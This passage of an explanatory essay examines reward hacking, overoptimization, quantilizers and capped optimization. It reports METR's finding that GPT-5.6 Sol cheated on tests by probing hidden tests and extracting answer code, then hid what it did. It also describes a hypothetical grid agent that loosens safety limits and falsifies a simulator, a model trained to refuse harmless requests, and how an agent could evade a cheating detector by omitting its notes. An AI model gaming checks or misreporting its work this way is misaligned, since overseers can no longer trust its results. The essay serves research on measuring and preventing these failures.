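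The penalty helped little even in the milder conditions of the gold-judge experiments. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that other training settings might change this.

Whether any of this happens in practice depends on the errors of real reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. Scores for text written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings that the larger model would wrongly give a very high score. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have diverged by 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 points. That is good evidence against catastrophic errors in that reward model. But the study was small, and light-tailed scores don't guarantee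 light-tailed errors. The reassuring results also assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true of real reward models.

### Can a developer find the peak?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know in advance when optimizing a proxy harder will stop helping. It draws on recent theorems about the gap between a proxy and the intended goal. If the goal has a heavier tail than the gap, optimization remains useful. As the gap's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, optimization becomes useless and then harmful, in some cases with unlimited loss. A developer would need a mathematical description of the goal to find out which case applies, and a developer who had one wouldn't need a proxy.

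Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimization, set by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model. The million-to-one bug supports their premise, since tests at low optimization pressure barely reveal it. Their conclusion is harder to defend, because if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can tell whether a proposed limit falls before it, or so early that it gives up most of the benefit. The theorems also cover only particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues think harmful optimization is a plausible default for general-purpose systems, but they have no measurements of the tails.

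Developers can do better if they can check a sample of answers properly. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, start from the best-of-n factor n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is an answer's rank, from 0 to 1, in the proxy's ordering. The average quality of the winner is therefore

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

where r(u) is the true quality of answers at rank u. They describe four possible curves as n grows. Quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Which one a developer gets depends on whether better-ranked answers are truly better at the bottom of the ordering and at the top.

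The curve can turn more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues claim that it can't. Suppose answers ranked between the 50th and 99th percentiles are good, and those above the 99th are bad except for the top 0.001%, which are good. The highest-ranked answer is then good 49% of the time with one draw, 92% with five, about 1% with 500, and almost always with a million. Stopping at the first decline would usually be the right choice, but the decline doesn't prove that more optimization could never help.

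Their practical method takes a sample of answers with both proxy and trusted scores, and calculates the number of draws at which the trusted score peaks. They also tuned a gentler selection method, which picks answer i with probability proportional to e^(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its proxy score. Setting λ to zero gives a random pick, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In one artificial test, the proxy matched the truth except among the top 5% of answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. From about 50 draws upwards, the tuned method achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. When they trained small proxies on noisy preference data, some produced the familiar peak. When a proxy consistently disagreed with the truth, it was best not to select at all.

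A company that can pay experts to grade a few thousand answers could use this method. It helps much less when no expert can grade the work, or when an error is so rare that the graded sample is unlikely to contain it.

### When the score is only pass or fail

Coding agents usually train on tests that return pass or fail, so no score can be enormous and the catastrophic result for heavy tails can't arise. But the tests can still reward the wrong thing. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a checker that tests only the final result can't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky guess or a trick.

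Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 10% of its attempts and passes the tests by cheating in another 1%. If it keeps trying until an attempt passes, it will end up with an honest solution 91% of the time. On a harder problem, it might succeed honestly in only 0.1% of attempts and still cheat in 1%, so only 9% of passing solutions would be honest. Retrying still raises the chance of getting an honest solution from 0.1% to 9%, but passing the tests is no longer good evidence that a solution is honest.

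Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a hidden cheat does. If a programmer will discard any bad patch, more attempts are better. Otherwise, a patch that cheats may end up in the product, because it passes the tests that would expose an ordinary failure. If an honest solution is worth +1, a visible failure 0 and a hidden cheat −1, then on the harder problem a single attempt is worth about −0.01 on average, and searching until something passes is worth −0.82. So on difficult work, with the same model and tests, extra search can be valuable or harmful depending on who checks the result.

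Reinforcement learning can make cheating more likely. It rewards a cheat that passes the tests as much as an honest solution, so on a hard problem, where the model finds cheats more often, it mostly reinforces cheating. A trick may also work on many more problems than an honest solution, which may help with only one.

### How long a job can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

Cheating now makes a leading model's abilities difficult to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before its release (METR, 2026). METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On METR's standard set-up, Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated.

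In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also tried to hide what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these runs, as Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports.

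| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Excluding the runs removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide confidence interval. The highest figure is far above the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

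The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 24. A customer who looked only at which tests passed would think Sol could handle jobs that take a person nearly seven working weeks. Under the usual rule, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The 11.3-hour figure may understate Sol's skill, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it couldn't cheat.

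This is strong evidence that the proxy and the intended goal have diverged in a leading system, but weak evidence that OpenAI optimized Sol too hard, since METR didn't compare Sol with a less-trained version. METR also notes that evaluation prompts can affect how often a model cheats. METR published its findings under an agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported a wider version of the problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

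### Better checks move the peak

Defenders of strong optimization can reasonably reply that developers should fix the score and keep optimizing, because overoptimization makes a system less useful but not necessarily less capable. Best-of-n doesn't change the underlying model, so replacing a bad scorer brings the good answers back immediately. Reinforcement learning does change the model, and Gao and colleagues didn't test whether their overoptimized models had lost any skill. But the agents in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* could evidently do the work honestly, since they completed as many tasks without most of the shortcuts.

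The gold-judge experiments support this advice. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores. In the best-of-n example, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 moves the peak from d = 2.5 to d = 5 and doubles its height. Reaching the new peak would take 200 billion samples, so in practice more sampling would always help. A developer who still drew 1,024 samples would get 47% more improvement than before.

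Developers can also replace the proxy as training goes on, using fresh judgements of the model's latest answers. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a developer does this k times at equal distances:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds are too short. The result is still a reason to pay for new judgements before giving up optimization. However, replacing the proxy doesn't reduce the share of each gain that is lost to random error.

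For coding agents, a better check might be a program that reads the record of each run and flags cheating. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network of 14 million parameters to do this. They used 7,114 recorded runs in which some agents had exploited their tests and others had worked honestly or refused to cheat. On tasks it hadn't seen, the detector caught 83% of the cheating runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the runs without cheating. The researchers estimate that it costs about one ten-thousandth as much per run as asking a leading language model to judge.

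The detector depended heavily on what the agents wrote about their own work. When Belenky and colleagues removed this text and left only the commands and their output, the detector caught 9% of the cheating runs at the same rate of false alarms. A version trained without the text caught 23%. The cheating agents were also following instructions to cheat, so a model that cheats on its own may leave different traces.

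If 1% of runs involve cheating, then even at the higher accuracy the detector would correctly flag 83 out of 10,000 runs and wrongly flag 495. A developer who penalized every flagged run would therefore mostly punish honest work. The penalty would also make the detector part of the score, and a model could keep cheating but avoid the penalty by no longer writing down what it is doing. The developer would then be left with the weaker detector.

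### What would a developer lose by easing off?

The effect of optimizing less depends on whether a product's real quality has already peaked, and companies don't publish enough to show this. A sensible company would stop when its best internal measure of quality stops improving. If that measure rewards some of the same flaws as the training score, it will keep rising for a while after real quality has begun to fall, and the company will stop too late. One of the production systems that Wahi describes came close to this. After a prompt revision, an AI judge approved 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%, because the system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

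## Can optimization be capped and still be useful?

If developers can't tell when more optimization will start to hurt, they could limit it in advance and accept a somewhat lower score. The limit would have to exclude strange plans that score highly for the wrong reasons but keep the system useful. The best-known design of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, presented in 2016.

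*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the idea with apples. Someone who picks at random from a large heap with one rotten apple will almost certainly get a good one. Someone who takes the apple that scores highest on an imperfect test is less safe, because the test may wrongly give the rotten apple the highest score. A quantilizer throws out the low-scoring apples and picks at random from the rest.

### How a quantilizer works

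A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, such as the plans a competent person might carry out, each weighted by how likely the person is to choose it. It then takes three steps:

1. It ranks the plans by their proxy score.
2. It keeps the best plans, up to a fraction q of the total probability.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to the original weights.

If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it becomes more like an ordinary optimizer that chooses the highest-scoring plan the person might ever produce.

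Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's two main theorems. The safety guarantee follows from the fact that no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of plan a, meaning any harm missing from the proxy score, and suppose it is never negative. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a, then

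E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = E_D[c]/q

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% does at most ten times as much expected harm as the base distribution. The designer only needs to know how much harm the base distribution does on average, not which plans are harmful. MIRI's *New paper*, which summarizes Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that lowers cancer rates by giving people another fatal disease. Such a plan might score very well, but people almost never propose one, so a quantilizer will rarely choose it.

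Taylor's other theorem concerns optimality. Suppose plans drawn from the base distribution have an average hidden cost of 0.01, and one particular plan is drawn once in a million times. That plan could have a cost of 10,000 without raising the average above 0.01. A system that always chooses it incurs a cost of 10,000 every time. A quantilizer with a q of 1% chooses it at most once in 10,000 times, so the plan adds at most 1 to its average cost.

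The general proof uses the same reasoning. In the worst case, all the hidden harm comes from the plan whose probability the system has increased by the largest factor. If a designer allows no plan's probability to rise by more than a factor of t, the system gets the highest average score by multiplying the probabilities of the best plans by t, starting with the highest-scoring, until they total 1. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. If the designer knows only the average hidden harm, no other strategy can guarantee better performance.

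Carey points out that a system has no such protection if it instead adds a bonus to each plan's score for resembling human behaviour and then chooses the plan with the highest total. It would still put all its probability on one plan, and the hidden cost of that plan could be enormous.

### The price of a tighter cap

The table shows the average proxy score of a quantilizer's plans, in standard deviations above the base average, assuming proxy scores follow a normal distribution. It also shows the average for best-of-n with n = 1/q.

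| Plans kept | Average score | Limit on expected cost, relative to the base | Average score of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.76 | 10 times | 1.54 (n = 10) |
| 1% | 2.67 | 100 times | 2.51 (n = 100) |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1,000 times | 3.24 (n = 1,000) |

Going from the top 10% to the top 1% improves the score by about half but multiplies the upper bound on harm by ten. Going on to the top 0.1% multiplies the bound by ten again and improves the score by only a quarter. A developer with a well-behaved score therefore gets most of the benefit from mild selection, and stronger selection gives up more and more safety for each unit of improvement.

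Best-of-n has the same guarantee, because it never makes an output more than n times as likely. If a company keeps the best of ten answers from its model, the expected hidden harm is at most ten times that of the model's ordinary answers. The quantilizer gets a higher average score under the same limit, as the optimality theorem implies, but the difference is small.

A limit on KL divergence restricts the average change in probability, whereas a quantilizer limits the largest change. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, and if scores are normally distributed, it averages 1.76 standard deviations above the mean. The best possible policy with the same divergence averages 2.15, but it makes a plan six standard deviations above the mean about 39,000 times as likely, compared with ten times for the quantilizer. A KL limit can therefore fail when the errors in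 a score are heavy-tailed, while the quantilizer's guarantee still holds.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best possible trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence, without assumptions about the language model or the reward model. In its experiments, best-of-n closely followed this limit. If that holds generally, no algorithm can get a much higher proxy score than best-of-n at the same divergence. To do much better, developers would have to improve the base distribution or the proxy itself.

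### When working plans are rare

The calculation looks much worse for the hard tasks that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Suppose only one plan in 10^12 works, and one plan in a million causes a disaster. To choose a working plan reliably, a quantilizer needs a q of about 10^-12, which is 40 bits of selection. The limit on the probability of disaster is then

10^-6 / 10^-12 = 1,000,000

This limit is useless because a probability can't be greater than one anyway. To keep the probability of disaster below 1%, a developer could set q no lower than one in 10,000, and the quantilizer would then find a working plan only once in 100 million attempts.

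This doesn't mean the selected plan would cause a disaster. If disasters are no more common among working plans than among others, the probability stays at one in a million however strong the selection is. But Raemon's dialogue about plans for curing cancer argues that working plans are especially likely to be dangerous, because most of them involve acquiring resources. The quantilizer's guarantee doesn't establish whether disasters are more common among working plans.

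The risk depends on how common disasters are in the base distribution compared with successes. If a fraction s of plans work and a fraction d are disastrous, a quantilizer that reliably picks working plans has a probability of disaster of at most about d/s. A trained model that proposes a working plan once in 16 attempts, with the same one-in-a-million disaster rate, would need a q of 1/16, which limits the probability of disaster to 16 in a million. So learned knowledge makes capping far more practical, as long as the training that makes working plans common doesn't also make disasters common. That condition is difficult to check. A developer would have to examine about three million ordinary plans and find no disasters to claim, at the usual 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a million are disastrous.

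Another difficulty is that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, as Taylor showed. MIRI illustrates why with an AI system that trades shares. Suppose a human trader makes a very large sale on one day in ten, and large sales always have the highest proxy score. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% of actions each day will make a large sale every day. The human would do this ten days in a row only once in ten billion times. If a long run of sales crashes a market, then making each day's action at most ten times as likely as it is for the human gives almost no protection. Applying the quantilizer to a whole ten-day plan restores the guarantee, but then the system has to foresee everything the plan will need to respond to. For an agent that runs for hundreds of steps, this is the problem Soares described with his biologist example.

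### Quantilizers in three games

Carey also showed that the guarantee depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. It assumes that a plan's true value can be far below its score but not far above it. More precisely, if a plan is never better than its score by more than b, and the average hidden loss in the base distribution is at most k, then

average true value ≥ average score − k/q − b(1 − q)/q

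The last term matters because unseen benefits can hide unseen harms. Suppose a person sometimes takes an action that is 1,000 points better than its score and equally often takes one that is 1,000 points worse. The errors average to zero, so the score seems accurate. But if the harmful action ranks near the top and the beneficial one near the bottom, a quantilizer will keep the harmful action and discard the beneficial one. If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If unseen benefits are unlimited but unseen losses are limited, either imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

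In 2019 Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the proxy score differed from the real goal. In Mountain Car, the goal was to get a car over a hill, but the score rewarded distance to the right. In Hopper, the goal was to make a one-legged robot move forward without falling over, but the score rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, but the real goal included a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a known trick for scoring points. Each quantilizer learned to imitate the best-scoring fraction of recorded human attempts.

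Reinforcement learning on the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved more of the real goal. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where the one that imitated the top 1% of recordings did much better and looser ones hardly improved on it. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The assumptions behind the guarantee held only in Video Pinball, which wasn't the task where quantilizers did best.

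One reason may be a shortage of data. Carey had 3,835 recordings for Hopper, so the top 1% contained about 38, but it would contain only nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball. The results are good evidence that a cap can beat unlimited optimization of a bad score, but weak evidence that capped optimization beats no optimization. A developer would need evidence of that second advantage before using it.

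### Setting the cap by how reliable the score is

Taylor's theorem also gives a way to choose q. If the average hidden cost in the base distribution is at most k, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q, so the developer should choose the q that maximizes this difference. For normally distributed scores, with costs in the same units, the best choices are as follows.

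| Average hidden cost, k | Best cap | Average score | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | top 18% | 1.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | top 2.6% | 2.32 | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | top 0.33% | 3.02 | 2.72 |

A more reliable score justifies harder optimization. In January 2023 Gillen, who later wrote the argument about hard tasks with Barnett, proposed making this the basis of an AI system's design. Instead of assuming that a developer knows the average hidden cost, his method estimates how reliable the proxy is:

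1. The system learns from labelled examples how valuable each possible policy might be, including how uncertain each estimate is.
2. The developer tests these estimates on examples that the system didn't learn from, which gives a limit on their average error for ordinary policies.
3. For each way of distributing its choices among the policies, the system calculates the worst result that this limit allows.
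4. It uses the distribution with the best worst case.

In Gillen's toy example with 40 policies, the equivalent of q fell from 0.63 to 0.02 as the proxy improved. The best distribution wasn't always a quantilizer. When the value estimates for the highest-scoring policies were very uncertain, the system avoided those policies and chose from the ones just below.

Gillen accepted that choosing at random inherently makes a system less useful, and that strong optimization would require great certainty about what people value. He expected the cap to limit capability severely until researchers found much better ways to teach AI systems values, and he acknowledged that developers would be tempted to bypass it. A cap calculated from test results may be harder to dismiss than an arbitrary one, but a company whose competitor has no cap would still have the same reason to remove it.

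The loss from capping also depends on how accurately developers can measure reliability. Gillen mentions an image classifier with an estimated error of 1.8%, for which theory could guarantee only an error below about 16%. Suppose the true hidden cost in the table above is 0.01, but the developer can prove only that it is below 0.09. The best cap changes from the top 2.6% to the top 17%, and the average score falls from 2.32 to 1.49. Poor measurement would remove more than a third of the improvement, even though the score is just as reliable.

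A more basic objection is that a system with accurate uncertainty about its goal doesn't need a separate cap. It should already expect little from a plan whose value is doubtful, so it can choose the plan with the highest expected value. The *AISC team report* by Gillen and others (June 2023) accepts that maximizing is always best when beliefs about the goal are well calibrated. A cap is worthwhile only if the designer thinks those beliefs are wrong in ways the system can't detect. This is a realistic worry, since people can label only outcomes they understand, and the tests in step 2 reveal little about plans unlike any in the examples.

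Gillen now says that most of his writing from before mid-2023 doesn't represent his current views on how difficult alignment is. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025), he proposed a cap that affects only suspicious plans. The developer writes more requirements than a task should need and has the system optimize for only some of them. For example, a robot that fetches coffee might plan only to put hot coffee on a desk within five minutes. The developer would then check that the plan makes no loud noises, uses a normal amount of energy and doesn't change the number of people in the house. If the plan fails the check, the system shuts down.

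A commenter objected that this cap has a drawback too, because a rule that blocks exploits will also block clever, unexpected solutions. Gillen replied that a plan that exploits the gap between the stated and the real goal is different from one that achieves the real goal in a surprising way. His reply works if the extra requirements include only things people actually want. "No loud noises" may be such a requirement, but "use the kettle in the kitchen" would rule out a better way of boiling water. Gillen also warns that the basic version fails if the planner has information about the check, because it will then make plans designed to pass the check.

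### How much information does a safe objective need?

Many of these proposals assume that a very capable system needs a cap. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to prove this for outcome-based objectives. They imagine a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and doing well in simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down when a sensor reading looks dangerous. The agent could cut outages by loosening the safety limits, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Engineers could ban each trick once they discovered it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to rule out in advance.

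Their proof compares two kinds of ignorance. An agent that acts at random knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, so it is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there. An agent that understands the world perfectly but pursues a random goal is much worse, because it may rearrange everything to reach that goal. The proof counts a result as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V† somewhere between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about what the designer wants:

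information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable agent pursues the best goal chosen without any information about the designer or the world. The KL term measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability V† differs from one that lands heads with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. For each outcome, there is some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in. The factor p is the highest of these chances.

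A simple case shows why p matters so much. Suppose all outcomes fall into a billion groups, and only one group is possible in the real world, but the designer can't know which. The agent will bring about the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that group. The proxy must therefore rank a safe outcome first in almost every group, and information about one group doesn't help with another. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the agent must be safe 99% of the time, the proxy needs about 9.8 bits of information per group, or 9.8 billion bits in total.

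A person who chooses the better of two answers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need about ten billion comparisons. Gao and colleagues used 100,000 to train their largest proxies. But 9.8 billion bits is about 1.2 gigabytes, far less than the text used to pretrain a language model. Some of that text contains information about what people want, although nobody knows how much of that information a proxy can use.

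Marklund and colleagues explain that the KL term grows with the number of bits needed to identify any safe outcome, which is about ten if one outcome in a thousand is safe. They suggest a far larger requirement for a coding agent, because specifying one complete outcome might take terabytes and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL term doesn't measure the length of a complete description. It would reach a terabyte only if safe outcomes were rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion. We therefore can't conclude from the theorem that the requirement is impractical until someone estimates how rare safe outcomes are and how predictable the world is.

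The main theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others. Under this assumption, an agent that learns people dislike a blackout on Monday can infer nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. An extended version groups similar outcomes into clusters, so that the agent can generalize perfectly within a cluster but not at all between clusters. Human preferences have much more structure than this. Suppose 40 yes-or-no features describe each outcome, and its value is a weighted sum of those features. Then 40 weights are enough to rank about a trillion possible outcomes, and at 32 bits per weight they take up 1,280 bits.

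Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalization would reduce the information requirement much, but their argument assumes that outcomes in the same cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a cluster contained 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one was attainable would be about one in 1,000, and the information requirement would fall by a factor of about 1,000. Similar outcomes are probably neither independent nor perfectly linked, so the reduction would be between these two cases.

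These objections weaken the conclusion that almost any outcome-based objective will lead to catastrophe, but they don't show that any particular objective is safe. A simple rule that ranks familiar outcomes correctly may fail for the extreme outcomes a very capable agent could reach. The theorem also applies only to an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for its proxy. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that current systems, which developers train for a limited time and then freeze, don't explicitly do this.

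### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues also studied an agent with a soft cap. It chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximize

λ·E_P[proxy] − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best policies that contain no information about the world or the designer. When λ is zero, the agent sticks to P₀. As λ grows, it cares more about the proxy score and less about staying close to P₀. The solution multiplies each policy's original probability by e^(λ × its proxy score) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Khalaf and colleagues used the same kind of weighting in their gentler alternative to best-of-n.

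Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, the agent does better on average with some proxy and some positive optimization strength λ than with no optimization. The theorem requires only that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with an example about answers instead of policies. A model gives answer A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer has the highest proxy score. The penalized objective gives the following results.

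| Optimization pressure, λ | Share of answer C | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 29 | 7% | 0.862 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.555 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.400 |

Moderate pressure helps because it mostly replaces B with A, but strong pressure replaces A with C. Beyond a λ of about 120, the model does worse than with no optimization. A quantilizer that picks from the top half gives answer A 96% of the time and C 4% of the time, for an average of 0.880, which is slightly better than the best λ achieves. But if it picked from only the top 2%, it would always give C.

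The initial improvement doesn't depend on these particular numbers. At λ = 0, true value improves at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy score and the true value in the base distribution. Optimizing a proxy therefore helps at first if the proxy tends to score better policies higher, and does harm immediately if it tends to score worse policies higher. Goldilocks' Law establishes that a helpful proxy exists, but it doesn't establish that the developer's proxy is helpful.

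The theorem also doesn't give the size of the improvement or the value of λ that achieves it. It holds even if the designer provides only a thousandth of a bit of information, so the improvement may be tiny. The improvement is also relative to a system like the robot lying on the floor, whereas a company needs a capped system that is better than its current product, or at least good enough to sell. Marklund and colleagues agree that limiting capability limits the value a system can produce. They would prefer to avoid the trade-off by letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works, so that the designer doesn't have to specify everything in advance.

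### Caps on today's models

Developers already apply soft caps by penalizing a model for diverging from its base distribution or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. The Qwen experiment described earlier suggests that such a cap can leave a model nearly as capable. Stopping after a third of the training lowered accuracy on new problems by about three percentage points when the model had one attempt, but with 256 attempts the less-trained model could solve more of them than the fully trained one. The cap would therefore improve results for a product that can draw many samples and check them.

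Developers can also cap selection at run time. Khalaf and colleagues proposed a version of best-of-n that draws a random number of answers, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the best. Because μ can be any positive number, developers can adjust selection more finely than by choosing between, say, three and four draws. No answer becomes more than 1 + μ times as likely as it is in a single draw, so this method has a guarantee like the quantilizer's.

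Several recent methods limit optimization only where the score is unreliable, much as Gillen suggested. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains a reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, then lowers the language model's reward for answers whose scores are uncertain. With a suitable weight on this penalty, the method reduced reward hacking and achieved better final performance than the other reward models tested. The paper also reports that a model trained with an ordinary reward model learned to refuse harmless requests, while the one trained with the uncertainty penalty kept answering them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar penalty to best-of-n by lowering the scores of answers that are unusual for the model. The number of draws stays the same, but an unusual answer is less likely to be selected.

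Another way to weaken optimization is to make the score less precise. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) found that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good answers, so training rewards meaningless differences. Its method runs the reward model several times with parts of the network randomly switched off, uses the variation in scores to estimate which differences are real, and groups the scores into a few levels. Once an answer reaches the top level, a higher original score earns no more reward. In both controlled and more natural tests, training on these levels led to less reward hacking and better models than training on the original scores.

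These results contradict the claim that weaker optimization always makes a system less useful. But the comparison favours the capped systems because the uncapped ones were already exploiting faulty scores. None of these experiments shows how a capped frontier model would do on work that takes weeks, where defenders of strong optimization expect the largest losses. The methods also reduce the pressure towards particular errors, so their success is partly due to better scoring.

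The same problem occurs in robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. It used best-of-n to choose movements that scored well for safety and task completion. As the number of candidates grew, the selection increasingly favoured movements with overly optimistic scores. The paper proposes spreading the choice over several high-scoring movements, so that one bad estimate can't determine what the robot does.

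No one seems to have published a test of a true quantilizer on a recent language model, and *Quantilization*, an online reference page, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A developer could easily build one by drawing 1,000 answers and picking at random from the ten with the highest scores. If scores are normally distributed, the chosen answer's score would average about 2.65 standard deviations above the base average. But keeping the best of 100 answers gives an average of 2.51 with a tenth of the computation, and both methods limit expected hidden harm to 100 times the base level.

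## Can a system be optimized hard without being rewarded for results?

A developer who distrusts a score can keep optimizing hard but change the objective, so that the system can't raise its score by changing the world. The new objective might reward accurate predictions, close imitation, or steps that a supervisor approves of.

### Rewarding accuracy

Pretraining already works like this. The text exists before training begins, so training can lower the prediction error only by changing the model. If an event happens with probability p and the model forecasts q, its average loss is

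−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q equals p. Even the best forecast of a fair coin costs 0.69 nats per toss, whereas the best forecast of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time costs 0.20. A model that learns from a fixed record of tosses can do no better than give the right probabilities. But if its developers kept scoring it on future tosses, it would do better by swapping the fair coins for biased ones.

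LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* makes the same point with a football example. A player on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose can make the prediction come true by playing badly. Accuracy is therefore a safe objective only if the forecasts can't affect the events that developers use to score them.

### The Scientist AI

The nonprofit LawZero, led by neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a powerful AI system on this principle. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the ways a system can affect the world. The design aims for high intelligence but limits the other two.

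In the 2025 design, a world model proposes theories and weights each one by how simple it is and how well it explains the data. A neural network then answers questions by averaging over the theories. If theories with 70% of the total weight imply that a drug works, and the rest imply that it doesn't, the network should give a 70% probability that the drug works.

Exact averaging would take far too much computation, so the network learns to approximate it in advance, another case of amortization. Given the data and the initial weights, each consistent question has one correct probability, and more training should bring the network closer to it. By contrast, when developers reward a system for results, more optimization can uncover exploits that weaker optimization would miss. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect their system to become safer as developers use more computation on it.

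A lot of that computation would go into searching for theories, which is selection on a huge scale. The search might also miss the best theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. They would give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed so that it doesn't overlook known science, but this doesn't ensure that it will discover anything new.

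A model that predicts human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, 2026) try to prevent this by changing the data. Software would label each record as either an established fact or something a person said. A sentence in a newspaper would become "this newspaper claimed X on this date", and the network would have to estimate separately whether X is true. They also require that no training signal depend on what happens after the system gives an answer.

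This removes any reward for influencing events, but forecasts can still influence them. Suppose publishing a 5% forecast of a bank's failure would keep its customers calm, while publishing a 90% forecast would start a panic, so either could turn out to be accurate. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, a question with only one correct answer. But a regulator who plans to publish the forecast needs to know what will happen once it is published. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), the newer design leaves any choice between self-fulfilling forecasts to the program around the predictor, which must follow rules that people wrote in advance and can inspect.

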